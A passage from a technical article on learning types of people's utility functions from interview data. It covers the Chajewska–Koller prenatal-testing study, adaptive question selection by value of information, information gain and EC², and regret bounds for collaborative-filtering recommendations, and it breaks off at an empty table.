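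They also propose reporting the most likely combination of type and weights. This is risky when types have different numbers of weights. The height of a probability density in 9 dimensions isn't comparable with the height of one in 33, and just rescaling the weights could change which combination ranks highest. The posterior probability of each type, calculated above, doesn't have this problem.

### Learning the types from incomplete interviews

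In practice the analyst has to learn the types without knowing which type anyone belongs to. The expectation-maximisation algorithm (EM) does this by alternating between two calculations. One uses each type's mean and spread to work out each woman's probable type, and the other uses those probable types to estimate the means and spreads. EM starts from a guess and repeats both calculations until the results stop changing.

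The first calculation, as in the previous example, finds the probability that each woman belongs to each type, and a Gaussian posterior for her weights if she does. The second updates the types, treating each woman as a fractional member of each one. A woman with a 0.98 probability of belonging to the first type counts as 0.98 of a person when the program updates that type, and as 0.02 of a person when it updates the other.

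Suppose the database holds just two answers, 0.9 and 0.3, and the current guess has the parameters above. The woman who answered 0.3 has a probability of 0.31 for the first type, where her estimated utility is 0.54, and 0.69 for the second, where it is 0.22. The first type's new mean is

(0.98 × 0.66 + 0.31 × 0.54) / (0.98 + 0.31) ≈ 0.63,

and the second type's mean rises to about 0.22 in the same way. The first type's share of the population goes from 0.5 to 0.65. When the program updates the spread of a type, it adds the remaining uncertainty about each woman's utilities to the differences between their estimates. Without this, shrinkage would make people of one type look more alike than they are.

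EM can also use incomplete interviews, since it skips any outcome that a particular woman didn't assign a value to. Chajewska and Koller needed this because the women had assigned values to only 22 of the 66 outcomes.

With so few people, a type could fit two or three women perfectly and nobody else. Chajewska and Koller guard against this by putting priors on the parameters: a Normal-Wishart prior on the mean and covariance of each type's weights, a similar prior on the noise, and a Dirichlet prior on the types' shares of the population. These priors are convenient because they act like imaginary earlier respondents, whose influence shrinks as the number of real respondents grows. If the prior for the first type's mean counts as two people with an average utility of 0.5, the update above gives (2 × 0.5 + 1.29 × 0.63) / (2 + 1.29) ≈ 0.55 instead of 0.63.

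### Scoring and searching for structures

EM finds the parameters for a given set of factorisations. To choose between sets, Chajewska and Koller score each by its marginal likelihood, the probability of the database averaged over all parameter values the prior allows.

Averaging over a model's possible parameter values penalises unnecessary complexity. Suppose a coin gives 6 heads in 10 tosses. A fair coin produces that exact sequence with probability 1/1,024, and a coin with a 60% chance of heads produces it with probability about 1/840. But a model in which any bias is equally likely has to average over all the biases that fit badly, so its probability for the sequence is only 1/2,310. The fair-coin model is therefore better supported, even though the flexible model includes a bias that fits better. In the same way, an extra interaction in a utility function has to improve the fit enough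 to offset the averaging over its possible weights.

Nobody can compute this average exactly when the types and weights are unobserved. Chajewska and Koller use an approximation by Peter Cheeseman and John Stutz. The program fills in the missing quantities with its best estimates, calculates the score for the completed database (for which a formula exists), and then corrects for having filled them in:

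log P(D | s) ≈ log P(D_c | s) + log P(D | ψ, s) − log P(D_c | ψ, s).

Here D is the real database, D_c the completed one, s the set of factorisations and ψ the parameters that EM found.

The search is greedy. At each step, the program tries small changes to the structure of one type at a time by adding an attribute to a subutility, removing one, or introducing a new subutility with a single attribute. It runs EM on every candidate, scores the results and moves to a better one. The search can get stuck at a structure that no small change improves, so the researchers restart it from random points. The number of types stays fixed during a search.

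### Three types among 51 women

The 51 women came from a counselling session at the University of California, San Francisco, for women who had not yet decided which prenatal test to have or, in some cases, whether to have one. Any types found among them are therefore based only on undecided women at one clinic.

Models with three types scored best under both elicitation methods. Models with several types scored substantially higher than models with one. Models whose types had different factorisations also scored higher than models whose types all shared the same one. The table gives the structures that Chajewska and Koller found and the number of weights each needs for the five attributes (test, fetus, loss, knowledge and later pregnancy). Each attribute that is not in a joint term has its own term.

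| Method | Type | Joint terms | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual analogue scale | 1 | none (fully additive) | 9 |
| | 2 | fetus and loss | 11 |
| | 3 | knowledge, fetus and loss; loss, later pregnancy and test | 33 |
| Standard gamble | 1 | loss and later pregnancy | 11 |
| | 2 | fetus and loss; loss and later pregnancy | 13 |
| | 3 | knowledge and test; test and fetus; fetus and loss; loss and later pregnancy | 19 |

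Some of this makes sense. For instance, loss and later pregnancy interact in all three standard-gamble types. Chajewska and Koller call the links between loss and both the fetus and later-pregnancy attributes "highly intuitive".

But no structure appears under both methods, although the same women answered both sets of questions. A difference in scale could partly explain this. If the visual scale stretches some parts of the range and compresses others, a function that is additive on one scale won't be additive on the other. Even then, a type's factorisation depends on how the interviewer asked the questions. Chajewska and Koller report only the structures of the types, not their members or sizes, so we can't tell whether the two methods grouped the same women together.

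The models are also large for the amount of data. The three standard-gamble types have 43 mean weights and 347 variances and covariances in total, and the researchers had 51 × 22 = 1,122 answers to estimate them from. If the types were equally common, each would have 17 women. Determining the covariance matrix of 19 weights takes at least 20 people, even if their weights are known exactly, so the estimate has to depend partly on the prior.

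The problem is worse for the third type on the visual analogue scale, which has 33 weights but only 22 valued outcomes. At least 11 independent combinations of its weights have no effect on the utility of any outcome the women valued. Asking more women the same questions would not help estimate these combinations.

### How many people it takes to find the types

Chajewska and Koller also tested their method on artificial populations, where they knew the right answer. Each had three attributes and 12 outcomes. The true structure was fully additive, partly factored (two subutilities that share an attribute) or fully connected (no independence). They generated 10 to 20 populations for each structure.

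| True population | People needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One type, additive | at most 2 | correct structure |
| One type, partly factored | 100–750 | correct structure |
| One type, fully connected | 200–500 | correct structure |
| Two types | 1,000–5,000 | correct, or wrong about one attribute in one subutility |

The program needs almost no data to find an additive structure because the score favours simple structures until the data contradict them. With two types and only 10 to 100 people, the program always returned one fully additive type and one fully connected type, whatever the true structures were.

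The 51 women fall in that range, and inferring their types is harder because there are five attributes and three types, and two-thirds of the outcomes are missing. The result also looks suspiciously similar. On the visual analogue scale, the program found one fully additive type and one with very large joint terms. Under both methods the structures are nested, so each type has all the interactions of the simpler ones and some more. A plausible reason is that, with few people, the easiest way to improve the score is to put everyone who fits a simple pattern into one type and everyone else into a flexible one.

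This largely undercuts the finding that types with different factorisations fit the women better than types with a shared one. In the artificial populations, the program found different factorisations from small samples even when the two types had the same one. The finding could still be true, since real types may be further apart than the artificial ones, but the program would probably have reported it even if it were false. Chajewska and Koller were right to be cautious about the size of their database.

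Research on related methods points to similar sample sizes. Wurpts and Geiser (2014), in *Is adding more indicators to a latent class analysis beneficial or detrimental?*, studied a method that sorts people into unobserved groups by their answers to simple items. The earlier recommendations they review are mostly for between 300 and 1,000 people. They also cite a study of a related clustering method in which the usual statistical criteria found the right number of groups only 42% of the time with 1,000 people. In their own simulations, using more items, or items that separated the groups more sharply, sometimes made up for a small sample. This may also apply to the prenatal study, in which each woman valued 22 outcomes. But Wurpts and Geiser specified the correct number of groups in advance, and their models had far fewer parameters than the prenatal study's.

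Finding groups takes more people when the groups overlap or data is missing. *Long‐Term Trajectories of Multidimensional Outcomes in Psychosis Following Early Intervention*, the protocol of a clinical study, cites a simulation of groups that change over time. It took 200 people to find two well-separated groups with complete data, but 800 when the groups were close together and a fifth of the data was missing.

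More interviews would help with the structures, but they might not settle how many types there are. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, prove that when the true groups don't have exactly the shape the model gives them, under mild conditions the posterior probability of any particular number of groups goes to zero as the data grow. The model keeps adding groups to correct for small errors in their shape. When they fitted Gaussians to data from two groups with sharper peaks and fatter tails, the inferred number of groups kept rising between 50 and 10,000 data points. It also rose when only 1% of the data came from a differently shaped distribution.

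Utilities can't be exactly Gaussian, because they lie between 0 and 1. Chajewska, Koller and Parr acknowledge this, but expect the part of the curve outside that range to be negligible in general. It may not be negligible for outcomes near the top of the scale. If a type's utilities for an outcome had a mean of 0.92 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the Gaussian would put 21% of them above 1.

Cai and colleagues show that if the analyst sets an upper limit on the number of groups, the posterior typically settles on that limit when the sample is very large. Chajewska and Koller considered no more than three types and found three. Their sample was only 51 women, so the theorem doesn't prove that the limit determined their result. When Cai and colleagues analysed data on mouse brain cells, they found the accepted number of cell groups with 100 cells, and got a wrong number only as they added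 more. But the theorem does mean that repeating the prenatal study with 5,000 women and a higher limit could well produce more types, even if the women were no more varied.

Getting the number of types wrong matters less to an adviser who only wants a good prior for the next patient. In the setting Cai and colleagues study, the estimated distribution still converges on the true one even when the number of types is wrong. In Chajewska and Koller's tests on further artificial populations, with four attributes and one or two types, the learned distribution also generally approached the true one as the sample grew. With 51 women, a simpler distribution may be a safer prior. Results from the single Gaussian that Chajewska, Koller and Parr used don't depend on the three types being real.

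## Choosing questions that reveal a new user's type

The analyst starts with the same prior for every new user, learned from earlier users. Each answer then makes some types more likely and others less likely. Because the model predicts how people of each type will answer, the analyst can compare possible questions before asking any.

### Updating the type probabilities

Suppose a population has three types, A, B and C, with prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. People of type A say yes to question 1 with probability 0.9, people of type B with probability 0.2, and people of type C with probability 0.1. Bayes' rule multiplies each type's prior by the probability that someone of that type gives the answer, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

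P(T = t | answer) = P(T = t) × P(answer | t) / Σ P(T = s) × P(answer | s), summed over all types s.

| Type | Prior | Prior × P(yes) | Posterior after yes | Prior × P(no) | Posterior after no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Total | 1 | 0.53 | 1 | 0.47 | 1 |

Answer probabilities like 0.9 and 0.2 reflect both variation within a type and people's errors. In the earlier example, the two types have mean utilities of 0.6 and 0.2 for an outcome, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each type. If nobody made errors, 98% of the first type and 2% of the second would say that their utility is above 0.4. Errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 change these figures to 81% and 19%.

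After each answer, the posterior becomes the prior for the next question. This simple version assumes that a user's answers are independent once her type is known, which often isn't true. A type B user may say yes to question 1 because she minds a miscarriage less than most people of her type. She will probably say yes to a similar question for the same reason, and the calculation will count the same peculiarity twice as evidence for type A. In the mixture model of Chajewska and Koller, the analyst can avoid this by updating the user's utilities within each type along with the type probabilities. Either way, Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed types, so it can produce near-certainty about a user who fits none of them.

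### What an answer is worth

An adviser has to choose between two plans. Plan 1 suits type A, and plan 2 suits types B and C. A plan has a utility of 1 if it suits the user and 0 otherwise. Before the adviser asks any questions, each plan has an expected utility of 0.50.

If the user answers yes to question 1, the adviser picks plan 1, which is right with probability 0.85. If the user answers no, the adviser picks plan 2, which is right with probability 0.89. The expected payoff with the question is therefore 0.53 × 0.85 + 0.47 × 0.89 = 0.87. The value of information is the improvement over not asking, 0.37.

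Once the user has answered question 1, question 2 has no value because its answer can't change the plan. Types A, B and C say yes to question 2 with probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1. If the user said no to question 1, a yes to question 2 raises the probability of type B from 0.51 to 0.83, and a no raises that of type C from 0.38 to 0.77. But both types get plan 2, and the probability of type A stays below 0.12 either way, so the adviser keeps plan 2. If the user said yes to question 1, the probability of type A stays at 0.80 or more, so the adviser keeps plan 1. Question 2 would have been worth 0.04 if the adviser had asked it first.

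Another rule chooses the question with the largest information gain, which is the expected fall in the entropy of the type probabilities. At the start, question 1 has an information gain of 0.45 bits and question 2 has 0.26, so both rules would begin with question 1. If the user answers no, question 2 then has a gain of 0.47 bits, slightly more than question 1 had at the start, even though the adviser has no use for the answer.

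Information gain makes sense when the analyst wants to know the type for its own sake or for later decisions not yet specified. With question 1 alone, the analyst's best guess of the type is right 69% of the time. Question 2 raises this to 83%, which would matter if a later decision treated B and C differently. *Entropy methods for adaptive utility elicitation* (Abbas, 2004) applies this rule directly to utilities, choosing at each stage the question that most reduces the entropy of their joint distribution.

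Both rules need a prior. Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, instead choose questions to reduce the largest loss that a recommendation could cause under any utility function consistent with the answers. This protects unusual users but doesn't use information about which types are common. It also works poorly with noisy answers if the analyst considers every type whose probability is still above zero. In the example, no answer rules out a type, so the largest possible loss stays at 1 whatever the adviser asks.

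### The smallest possible number of questions

A series of n yes/no questions has 2ⁿ possible sequences of answers. Telling K types apart with certainty requires at least K different sequences, so some users must answer at least log₂ K questions, even without noise. Rounded up, this minimum is two questions for three types and four for 16 types.

The average number of questions can be lower if some types are more common than others. With priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first question in an ideal interview is one that only type A, the most common, answers with yes. A second question is needed only after a no, to separate the other two types, so the average is 1.5 questions. The average can never be lower than the entropy of the prior, which is 1.49 bits here and equals log₂ K when all K types are equally likely.

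Noise raises this floor because each answer carries less information. If people give the wrong answer 10% of the time, an answer carries at most 0.53 bits. Identifying one of 16 equally likely types with near-certainty then takes at least 4/0.53, or about 7.5, questions on average. The floor is much higher if the types answer in similar ways. When half of the types say yes with probability 0.6 and the other half with probability 0.4, an answer carries at most 0.03 bits, so the floor rises to nearly 140 questions.

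Even without noise, a question can separate the types poorly by singling out too few of them. An interviewer who tests for the 16 types one at a time needs 8.4 questions on average instead of 4.

*Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) points out that when answers are noisy, some chance of error can remain even after every available test. An analyst who has only questions 1 and 2, for example, can't do better than the 83% above.

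An adviser who only needs to choose a plan needs fewer answers, because the number of plans then replaces K. Only four strategies were ever best in the prenatal data, so the minimum there is two questions. The decision-tree questionnaires of Chajewska and colleagues took up to six, partly because each question could concern only one or two outcomes.

### Planning several questions ahead

The value of information calculated above is a one-step value, because it assumes that the adviser chooses a plan right after the answer. This assumption can make a useful series of questions look worthless.

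The example with three types shows the problem. Suppose the user has said no to question 1, and the adviser has two more questions with the same answer probabilities, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, and independent errors. A yes to one of them raises the probability of type A from 0.11 to 0.41, which isn't enough to switch to plan 1, so each question has a one-step value of zero. But two yeses raise the probability to 0.78, so the adviser should switch. Asking one question, and the other only after a yes, raises the expected payoff from 0.89 to 0.96 and takes 1.24 questions on average.

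Craig Boutilier of the University of Toronto addresses this in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (2002) by treating the whole interview as one decision problem. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a model of someone who acts repeatedly without seeing the true state of the world, and learns about it from noisy observations. Here the hidden state is the user's utility function, which stays the same throughout. At each step, the system either asks a question, at some cost, or makes a decision, which ends the interview. If P is the current probability distribution over utility functions, the value of being at that point in the interview is

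V(P) = max { max over d of EU(d | P), max over q of [ −c(q) + γ Σ P(r | q) × V(P_r) ] }.

In this formula, d is a decision, q is a question with cost c(q), and P_r is the distribution after answer r. The discount factor γ makes later payoffs count a little less. The one-step rule would replace V(P_r) with the best expected utility available if the interview ended after that answer.

Boutilier's example has seven outcomes and six equally common types. Outcomes 1 to 6 form a ring. Each type likes one pair of neighbours, with utilities between 0.9 and 1, and dislikes the other four, with utilities below 0.1. Every type's utility for outcome 7 is between 0.7 and 0.8. One decision gives outcome 7 for certain. The other six decisions are gambles, one for each pair of neighbours, that give each outcome in the pair with probability 1/2.

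Before any questions are asked, outcome 7 is the best choice, with an expected utility of 0.75 against 0.35 for each gamble. If the user says she likes outcome 6, two types remain, and the best gamble is worth 0.95 to one and 0.50 to the other. Its average of 0.725 is still below 0.75. If she says she doesn't like outcome 6, four types remain and the best gamble is worth only 0.50. No single answer changes the decision, so the one-step value of every question is zero.

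However, the answers to two or three well-chosen questions identify her type and lead to a gamble worth 0.95. Without noise, identifying her type takes 2.67 questions on average, close to the minimum of log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58. With Boutilier's penalty of 0.02 per question, and ignoring discounting, planning ahead gives her about 0.90 instead of 0.75.

Boutilier built this example to show the one-step rule failing, so it isn't evidence of how often the rule fails with real users. Planning ahead is also hard to compute. When answers are noisy, each one splits every component of the distribution in two, so one component can become 1,024 after ten answers. The program has to drop the least likely components or fit a simpler mixture with EM. It also approximates V in advance, which took over three hours for a problem with four outcomes and six decisions. Choosing a question during the interview then takes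 a few hundredths of a second.

The 2002 program generally asked few questions, but Boutilier reports that it frequently got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions because its approximation of V was too crude. The program was therefore not a reliable way to conduct an interview, although the formulation correctly defines a good one.

### Guarantees for choosing one question at a time

A greedy method chooses whichever question looks best now, without planning ahead. It takes much less computation than a full plan but can require more questions. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) gives bounds on how many more for several greedy methods.

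When there is no noise and everyone of a type gives the same answers, choosing the question that maximises information gain is equivalent to generalised binary search, which chooses the question that is expected to rule out the most probability. Under these conditions, it needs on average at most ln(1/p_min) + 1 times as many questions as the best possible interview, where p_min is the prior probability of the rarest type. For 16 equally likely types, the factor is 3.8. Finding a method with a substantially better guarantee is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient algorithm for it.

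With noise and within-type variation, people of the same type can give different sets of answers. Golovin and colleagues treat each possible set of answers as a separate hypothesis and group the hypotheses by type. The interview only has to find the right group, but binary search may waste questions on differences within a group. Suppose there are n equally likely hypotheses, all but one in the same group, and each question tests for a single hypothesis. One question about the exception would identify the group. Binary search rates all n questions equally, so it may ask n/2 of them on average.

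Information gain about the groups avoids that mistake, but both it and the one-step value of information can do badly. Golovin and colleagues prove this with an abstract example that we can picture as an interview with a confusing scale. There are 16 equally common types, and half of the people in each type read the scale upside down and reverse their answers. One check question reveals whether a user does this, and four ordinary questions then identify her type. But the check question reveals nothing about her type by itself, and neither does any one ordinary question, since the answer may be reversed. Both greedy rules therefore give all five questions a value of zero and test for one type at a time, which takes 8.4 questions on average instead of 5. With 1,024 types, it takes about 512 instead of 11.

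Their own greedy method, EC², avoids this problem. It links every pair of hypotheses that belong to different groups and gives each link a weight equal to the product of the two hypotheses' probabilities. A question cuts a link if the answer rules out at least one of the two hypotheses, and EC² picks the question that cuts the most weight on average. In the upside-down example, the check question cuts 75% of the weight by ruling out half of the hypotheses, while testing for a single type cuts only 18% on average. EC² therefore finds the type in five questions.

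The proof that EC² works in general relies on diminishing returns. Under EC²'s measure, a question never becomes more useful as other answers come in, so the method can't overlook a question that only becomes useful later. On average, its questions take at most 2 ln(1/p_min) + 1 times the least possible effort. If noise makes certainty impossible, the method aims for the decision the analyst would make after hearing every answer, and the same kind of bound holds.

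With noise, however, p_min is the probability of the rarest combination of a type and a pattern of errors, which can make the bound very weak. Suppose there are 16 equally likely types and ten questions, each with an independent 10% chance of a wrong answer. The rarest combination has ten errors and a probability of 1/16 × 0.1¹⁰. Under the bound, EC² could then ask up to 53 times as many questions as the best interview, which guarantees nothing when there are only ten questions. Golovin and colleagues have a better bound for questions of equal cost. It depends on the number of error patterns rather than their probabilities, but it still grows with every noisy question.

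Their experiments are more useful as practical evidence. The types were four theories of how people choose between gambles: expected value, prospect theory, constant relative risk aversion, and a theory that people weigh a gamble's mean, spread and skewness. Each question was a choice between two lotteries with different chances of losing $10, getting nothing or winning $10. In 1,000 simulated interviews with answers generated by the logit choice rule, a fast approximation of EC² identified the right theory most often. Information gain came next, ahead of random questions, while binary search and the one-step value of information did significantly worse than random.

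Value of information may have done poorly because one noisy answer often can't change which theory is most probable. The rule then has little basis for choosing between questions, as in Boutilier's example. The approximation of EC² lost its advantage over information gain when people of the same type could have slightly different parameters. In 500 such interviews, information gain did marginally better. This version is closer to the types in this literature, so information gain looks like a reasonable choice when the aim is to find the type.

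Golovin and colleagues also asked each of 11 people 30 questions, and paid them according to one of their choices. Expected value described seven people best, prospect theory two, and the other two theories one each. Two noise-free answers would be enough to separate four types, so 30 questions is many more than the minimum. The experiment shows that the method can sort real people into types, but not that it sorts them correctly, because nobody knew their true types.

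### An adaptive interview for the prenatal decision

Chajewska, Koller and Parr use the one-step value of information in their interview, because calculating the value of every possible series of later questions is intractable. Their program repeats four steps:

1. Find the best strategy under the current distribution of the woman's utilities.
2. Estimate the expected utility loss from recommending it, and stop if the loss is below a chosen threshold.
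3. Otherwise, ask the question with the highest one-step value.
4. Update the distribution with her answer.

The first step needs only the mean of each utility, because a strategy's expected utility is a weighted sum of utilities. To estimate the loss, the program draws many utility functions from the current distribution, finds the best strategy for each, and averages the utility that women with those functions would lose by following the recommendation instead. In the example with types A, B and C, the expected loss is 0.15 after a yes to question 1 and 0.11 after a no. With a threshold of 0.12, the program would stop after a no and continue after a yes.

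This stopping rule doesn't fix the problem of planning only one step ahead. In Boutilier's example, recommending outcome 7 has an expected loss of 0.20, so the program wouldn't stop if the threshold were below 0.20. But every question would have a value of zero, so the program would have no basis for choosing the next one.

#### Which cut-offs to consider

Like the lottery questions of 1998, each question in effect asks whether the woman's utility for an outcome is above some cut-off c, called a split point. The program has to check only a few of the infinitely many possible cut-offs.

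The two plans from the clustering example show why. Suppose the utility of o1 is 1 and the mean utility of o2 is 0.4. Plan 1 is then worth 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.94, and plan 2 is worth 0.85 + 0.15 × u(o3). These two straight lines cross at u(o3) = 0.6, so plan 2 is better only when u(o3) is above 0.6.

If the analyst asks about a cut-off of 0.5 and chooses plan 2 after a yes, everyone with u(o3) between 0.5 and 0.6 gets the wrong plan. Moving the cut-off to 0.6 corrects this. If u(o3) is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the question is worth 0.01125 at a cut-off of 0.5, 0.012 at 0.6 and 0.009 at 0.8. Choosing the cut-off by information gain would give 0.5, because that splits the population in half.

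The same argument shows that the best cut-off is always at a point where two strategies are equally good. Many of these points can be ruled out, because raising the cut-off raises the average utility of the people on each side of it, and a strategy that stops being best on one side can't become best there again. For n strategies that are each best somewhere, this leaves at most 2n − 1 cut-offs to check. With 18 strategies, that is at most 35 cut-offs, compared with 153 pairs of strategies that might cross.

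This reasoning also works when the utilities of different outcomes are correlated, as long as they follow a single joint Gaussian distribution. The expected values of the other utilities are then linear in the utility being asked about, so the value of each strategy is too.

#### Updating a mixture

With several types, an answer changes both the probability of each type and the distribution of utilities within each type. In the earlier example of two equally common types with mean utilities of 0.6 and 0.2, a user might say that her utility is below 0.5. This is true of 16% of the first type and almost all of the second, so Bayes' rule lowers the first type's probability from 0.50 to 0.14. If she does belong to the first type, her expected utility falls from 0.60 to 0.45, because she must be near the bottom of that type's range.

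The straight-line argument fails for a mixture because an answer about one outcome can shift the probabilities of the types, which changes the other utilities in a more complicated way. Chajewska, Koller and Parr therefore propose replacing the mixture with a single Gaussian when choosing the next question, while using the full distribution to decide when to stop. This makes the calculation manageable but discards some information about types. For example, the two types above would become one bell curve centred on 0.4.

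The program also treats every answer as correct, so if a woman makes a mistake, it permanently rules out her true utility. Boutilier's version allows for errors, with a 3% chance of a wrong answer in the examples. The cut-offs the 2000 program chooses give it some protection, since people answer most reliably when they are far from indifference. On average, the cut-off was 0.41 from the woman's true utility in the first question, 0.21 in the second and 0.13 in the third. Under the logit choice rule with β = 20, the error rates at those distances would be about 0.03%, 1.5% and 7%.

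#### Results for 51 women

Chajewska, Koller and Parr tested the program on the utility functions of the 51 women who had completed both interviews. They learned the prior from four-fifths of the women, interviewed the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had tested everyone. They ran the test separately for each maternal age and with two thresholds for expected loss, the stricter being 0.02. The ranges in the table cover the different ages.

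| | Looser threshold | Threshold of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 2.3–3.9 | 5.9–9.0 |
| Fewest questions | 2 | 3 |
| Most questions | 16 | 16 |
| Average utility loss | 0.01–0.04 | 0.001–0.015 |
| Largest utility loss | 0.28 | 0.087 |

Chajewska, Koller and Parr report that the 1998 questionnaire needed many more questions than these short interviews. Its average loss was similar to their method's under the looser threshold and substantially higher under the stricter one.

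The worst cases are less comfortable. A loss of 0.28 is equivalent to a 28% risk of death. The stopping rule limits the loss averaged over all the women who might have given the same answers, so it can't prevent a large loss for an unusual woman. The stricter threshold reduced the largest loss to 0.087 at the cost of a few more questions on average, which seems a good trade for a medical decision. (The paper also gives standard deviations, but they must be wrong as labelled. For the number of questions they are at least 12, and numbers between 2 and 16 can't have a standard deviation above 7.)

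The program usually overestimated the loss, so it tended to ask too many questions. But the answers came from stored utility functions, so these simulated women never got tired or contradicted themselves. Real interviews would probably produce larger losses, though a short interview would be less tiring than a long one.

The results provide little evidence about types. Because the database was small, the prior was a single Gaussian with no correlations between outcomes. The program therefore had no types to identify, and an answer about one outcome revealed nothing about any other. The interviews were short because the prior gave the usual range of each utility and the questions covered only outcomes that could change the decision. This supports using a prior from earlier patients. To test whether types also help, researchers would have to run the same interviews with a mixture as the prior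 and compare the number of questions needed to reach the same loss.

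## Sharing answers across many users

One person's answers describe only that person, but they help other users indirectly by changing the analyst's estimate of what people of a type are like. That estimate is part of the prior for everyone who may belong to the type.

Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the share of type A users who would say yes to a question, and starts by treating every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If 8 of the first 10 type A users say yes, the estimate is (8 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 0.75. If an eleventh also says yes, it rises to 10/13 = 0.77. If the analyst were only 50% sure that the eleventh user is type A, the estimate would rise half as far, to 0.76. If a new user has a 60% probability of being type A, their predicted chance of saying yes rises by 60% of the change in the type A estimate.

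Another answer matters much less once a type's preferences are well known. If 800 of 1,000 type A users have already said yes, another yes raises the estimated probability of a yes by 0.0002. Later users benefit from earlier answers, but their own answers add very little, so the analyst can eventually stop conducting full interviews.

### How many questions sharing saves

If 10,000 users each value 22 outcomes, they make 220,000 assessments. Suppose instead that 200 people complete the full interview and the other 9,800 answer six questions each. The total is then 200 × 22 + 9,800 × 6 = 63,200, a saving of 71%. At the pace of Kuppermann's interviews, ten outcomes an hour, this cuts the time from 22,000 hours to 6,320. (The saving is larger if the six are yes/no questions.)

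The short interviews make up 93% of the remaining total, so the analyst can run more full ones. With 1,000 full interviews the total is 76,000, and with 5,000 it is 140,000, which still saves 36%.

The saving is real only if the short interviews lead to good decisions. This requires, first, that the people in the full interviews resemble the rest. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, note that earlier users' choices give an informative prior when those users' preferences come from the same population as the new user's and they did a comparable task. For example, types learned from the undecided women in the prenatal database may not suit women who have already decided.

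There must also be enough full interviews to identify the types. Two hundred may be too few, judging by Chajewska and Koller's tests on artificial populations.

Finally, six answers have to be enough to choose well for each user. Even with the stricter threshold of Chajewska, Koller and Parr, the average loss was as high as 0.015 at some ages, which is equivalent to a 1.5% risk of death. Few people would accept that risk to avoid an hour and a half of questions, though the short interview is clearly better for choosing a film. A fair comparison would also count the mistakes that tired people make in long interviews.

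### Learning types from recommendations

A new film service has to recommend films from the first day and learn from customers' reactions, because it can't interview each customer at length first. *Regret Bounds and Regimes of Optimality for User-User and Item-Item Collaborative Filtering* (Bresler and Karzand, 2019) studies this situation in a simple model.

At each step, the system recommends one item to each of N users, and each user reports a like or a dislike. No user gets the same item twice. Each user belongs to one of q_U user types, and each item to one of q_I item types. A table with a row for each user type and a column for each item type determines all the preferences. If the entry for user type 3 and item type 8 is "like", every type 3 user likes every type 8 item. Each entry is set by a fair coin toss, and the system initially has no information about the table or anyone's type.

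Bresler and Karzand measure performance by regret, which here means the expected number of disliked recommendations per user. Random recommendations have a regret of T/2 after T steps.

Their user-based strategy first recommends the same r random items to everybody, where r is 2 log₂(N q_U²), rounded up. It puts users who agree on all of these items into one group. After that, when somebody likes a new item, the system recommends it to the rest of their group. The regret is at most

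- T/2, for T up to r;
- r/2 + (2q_U + 2) × T/N + 2, for larger T.

The first phase is short because two types agree about a random item only half the time, so each further item halves the chance of confusing them. In the second phase, one user of each type has to try each new item, and all N users benefit from these q_U trials. With 10,000 users and 500 types, r is 63, and users dislike at most about 10% of the recommendations after that.

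The item-based strategy looks for items that the same users rate alike. Each user tries an item from each group, and the system then recommends the rest of the groups they liked. After a start-up period, the regret is at most

C × (log T + √(q_I × log(N q_I) × T/N)),

where C is a constant. (For very large T, it grows in proportion to T × log(N q_I)/N.)

Karzand and Bresler (2025), in *Optimal Sequential Recommendations*, explain the square root by weighing two costs. Suppose the system learns about ℓ of the item types. Each user has to try about 2ℓ items to cover them, since some of the items turn out to be of the same type, and dislikes half. The system also has to find enough new items of the ℓ types to give each user T items they like. Only a fraction ℓ/q_I of new items belong to these types, and each user likes half of those, so the system has to sort about 2T × q_I/ℓ items. Sorting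 an item takes ratings from about r_I = 2 log₂(N q_I) users, half of whom dislike it. Dividing this cost among N users gives a total regret per user of about

ℓ + T × q_I × r_I/(ℓ × N).

This is smallest when ℓ = √(T × q_I × r_I/N), which makes the regret 2ℓ. With 10,000 users, 2,000 item types and 1,000 recommendations per user, the system should learn about only 99 of the item types, which is enough to give users a good supply of items they like.

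If there are more user types than users, most users have a type to themselves, and Bresler and Karzand's results hold with N in place of q_U. The user-based bound then exceeds 2T, which is worse than recommending at random, because most users have nobody of their own type to learn from. The item-based bound doesn't contain q_U, so that strategy still works. Ratings can show which items are similar even if no two people have the same tastes.

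### Using both kinds of type

The user-based strategy needs about log q_U ratings from every user before it can compare them, and adding users doesn't shorten this start-up period. The item-based strategy can compare items much faster because many users can rate an item at the same time. As the number of users grows, its start-up period shrinks to a few recommendations.

Bresler and Karzand proved that the user-based strategy is nearly optimal when the items have no useful structure, and that the item-based strategy is nearly optimal when every user has their own type. Their 2025 paper covers the cases between these extremes with one algorithm that can use both user types and item types. It groups the users, shows a sample of items to one user from each group, and matches new items to the sample by collecting a few ratings. If one member of a group likes an item, the algorithm recommends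 all matching items to the whole group.

This makes trying out an item type much cheaper. In the item-based strategy every user has to try it, but with user groups only q_U of the N users do. Karzand and Bresler find five regimes, and show that their algorithm's regret is within logarithmic factors of the best possible in each:

| Regime | Approximate regret | What the system uses |
|---|---|---|
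| Start | T | nothing yet |
| Items only | 1 + √(q_I × T/N) | some item types |
| Users only | log q_U + q_U × T/N | user types |
| Both | log q_U + √(q_I × q_U × T)/N | user types and some item types |
| Long run | log q_U + q_I × q_U/N + log q_I × T/N | user types, all item types and the whole table |

Which regimes occur depends on the population. If there are fewer than log q_I user types, the user-based strategy is best in the long run, and combining the two strategies never helps.

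The next table uses Karzand and Bresler's rough formulas to estimate the number of disliked recommendations per user in a population with 500 user types and 2,000 item types.

| Users | Recommendations each | Random | User-based | Item-based | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
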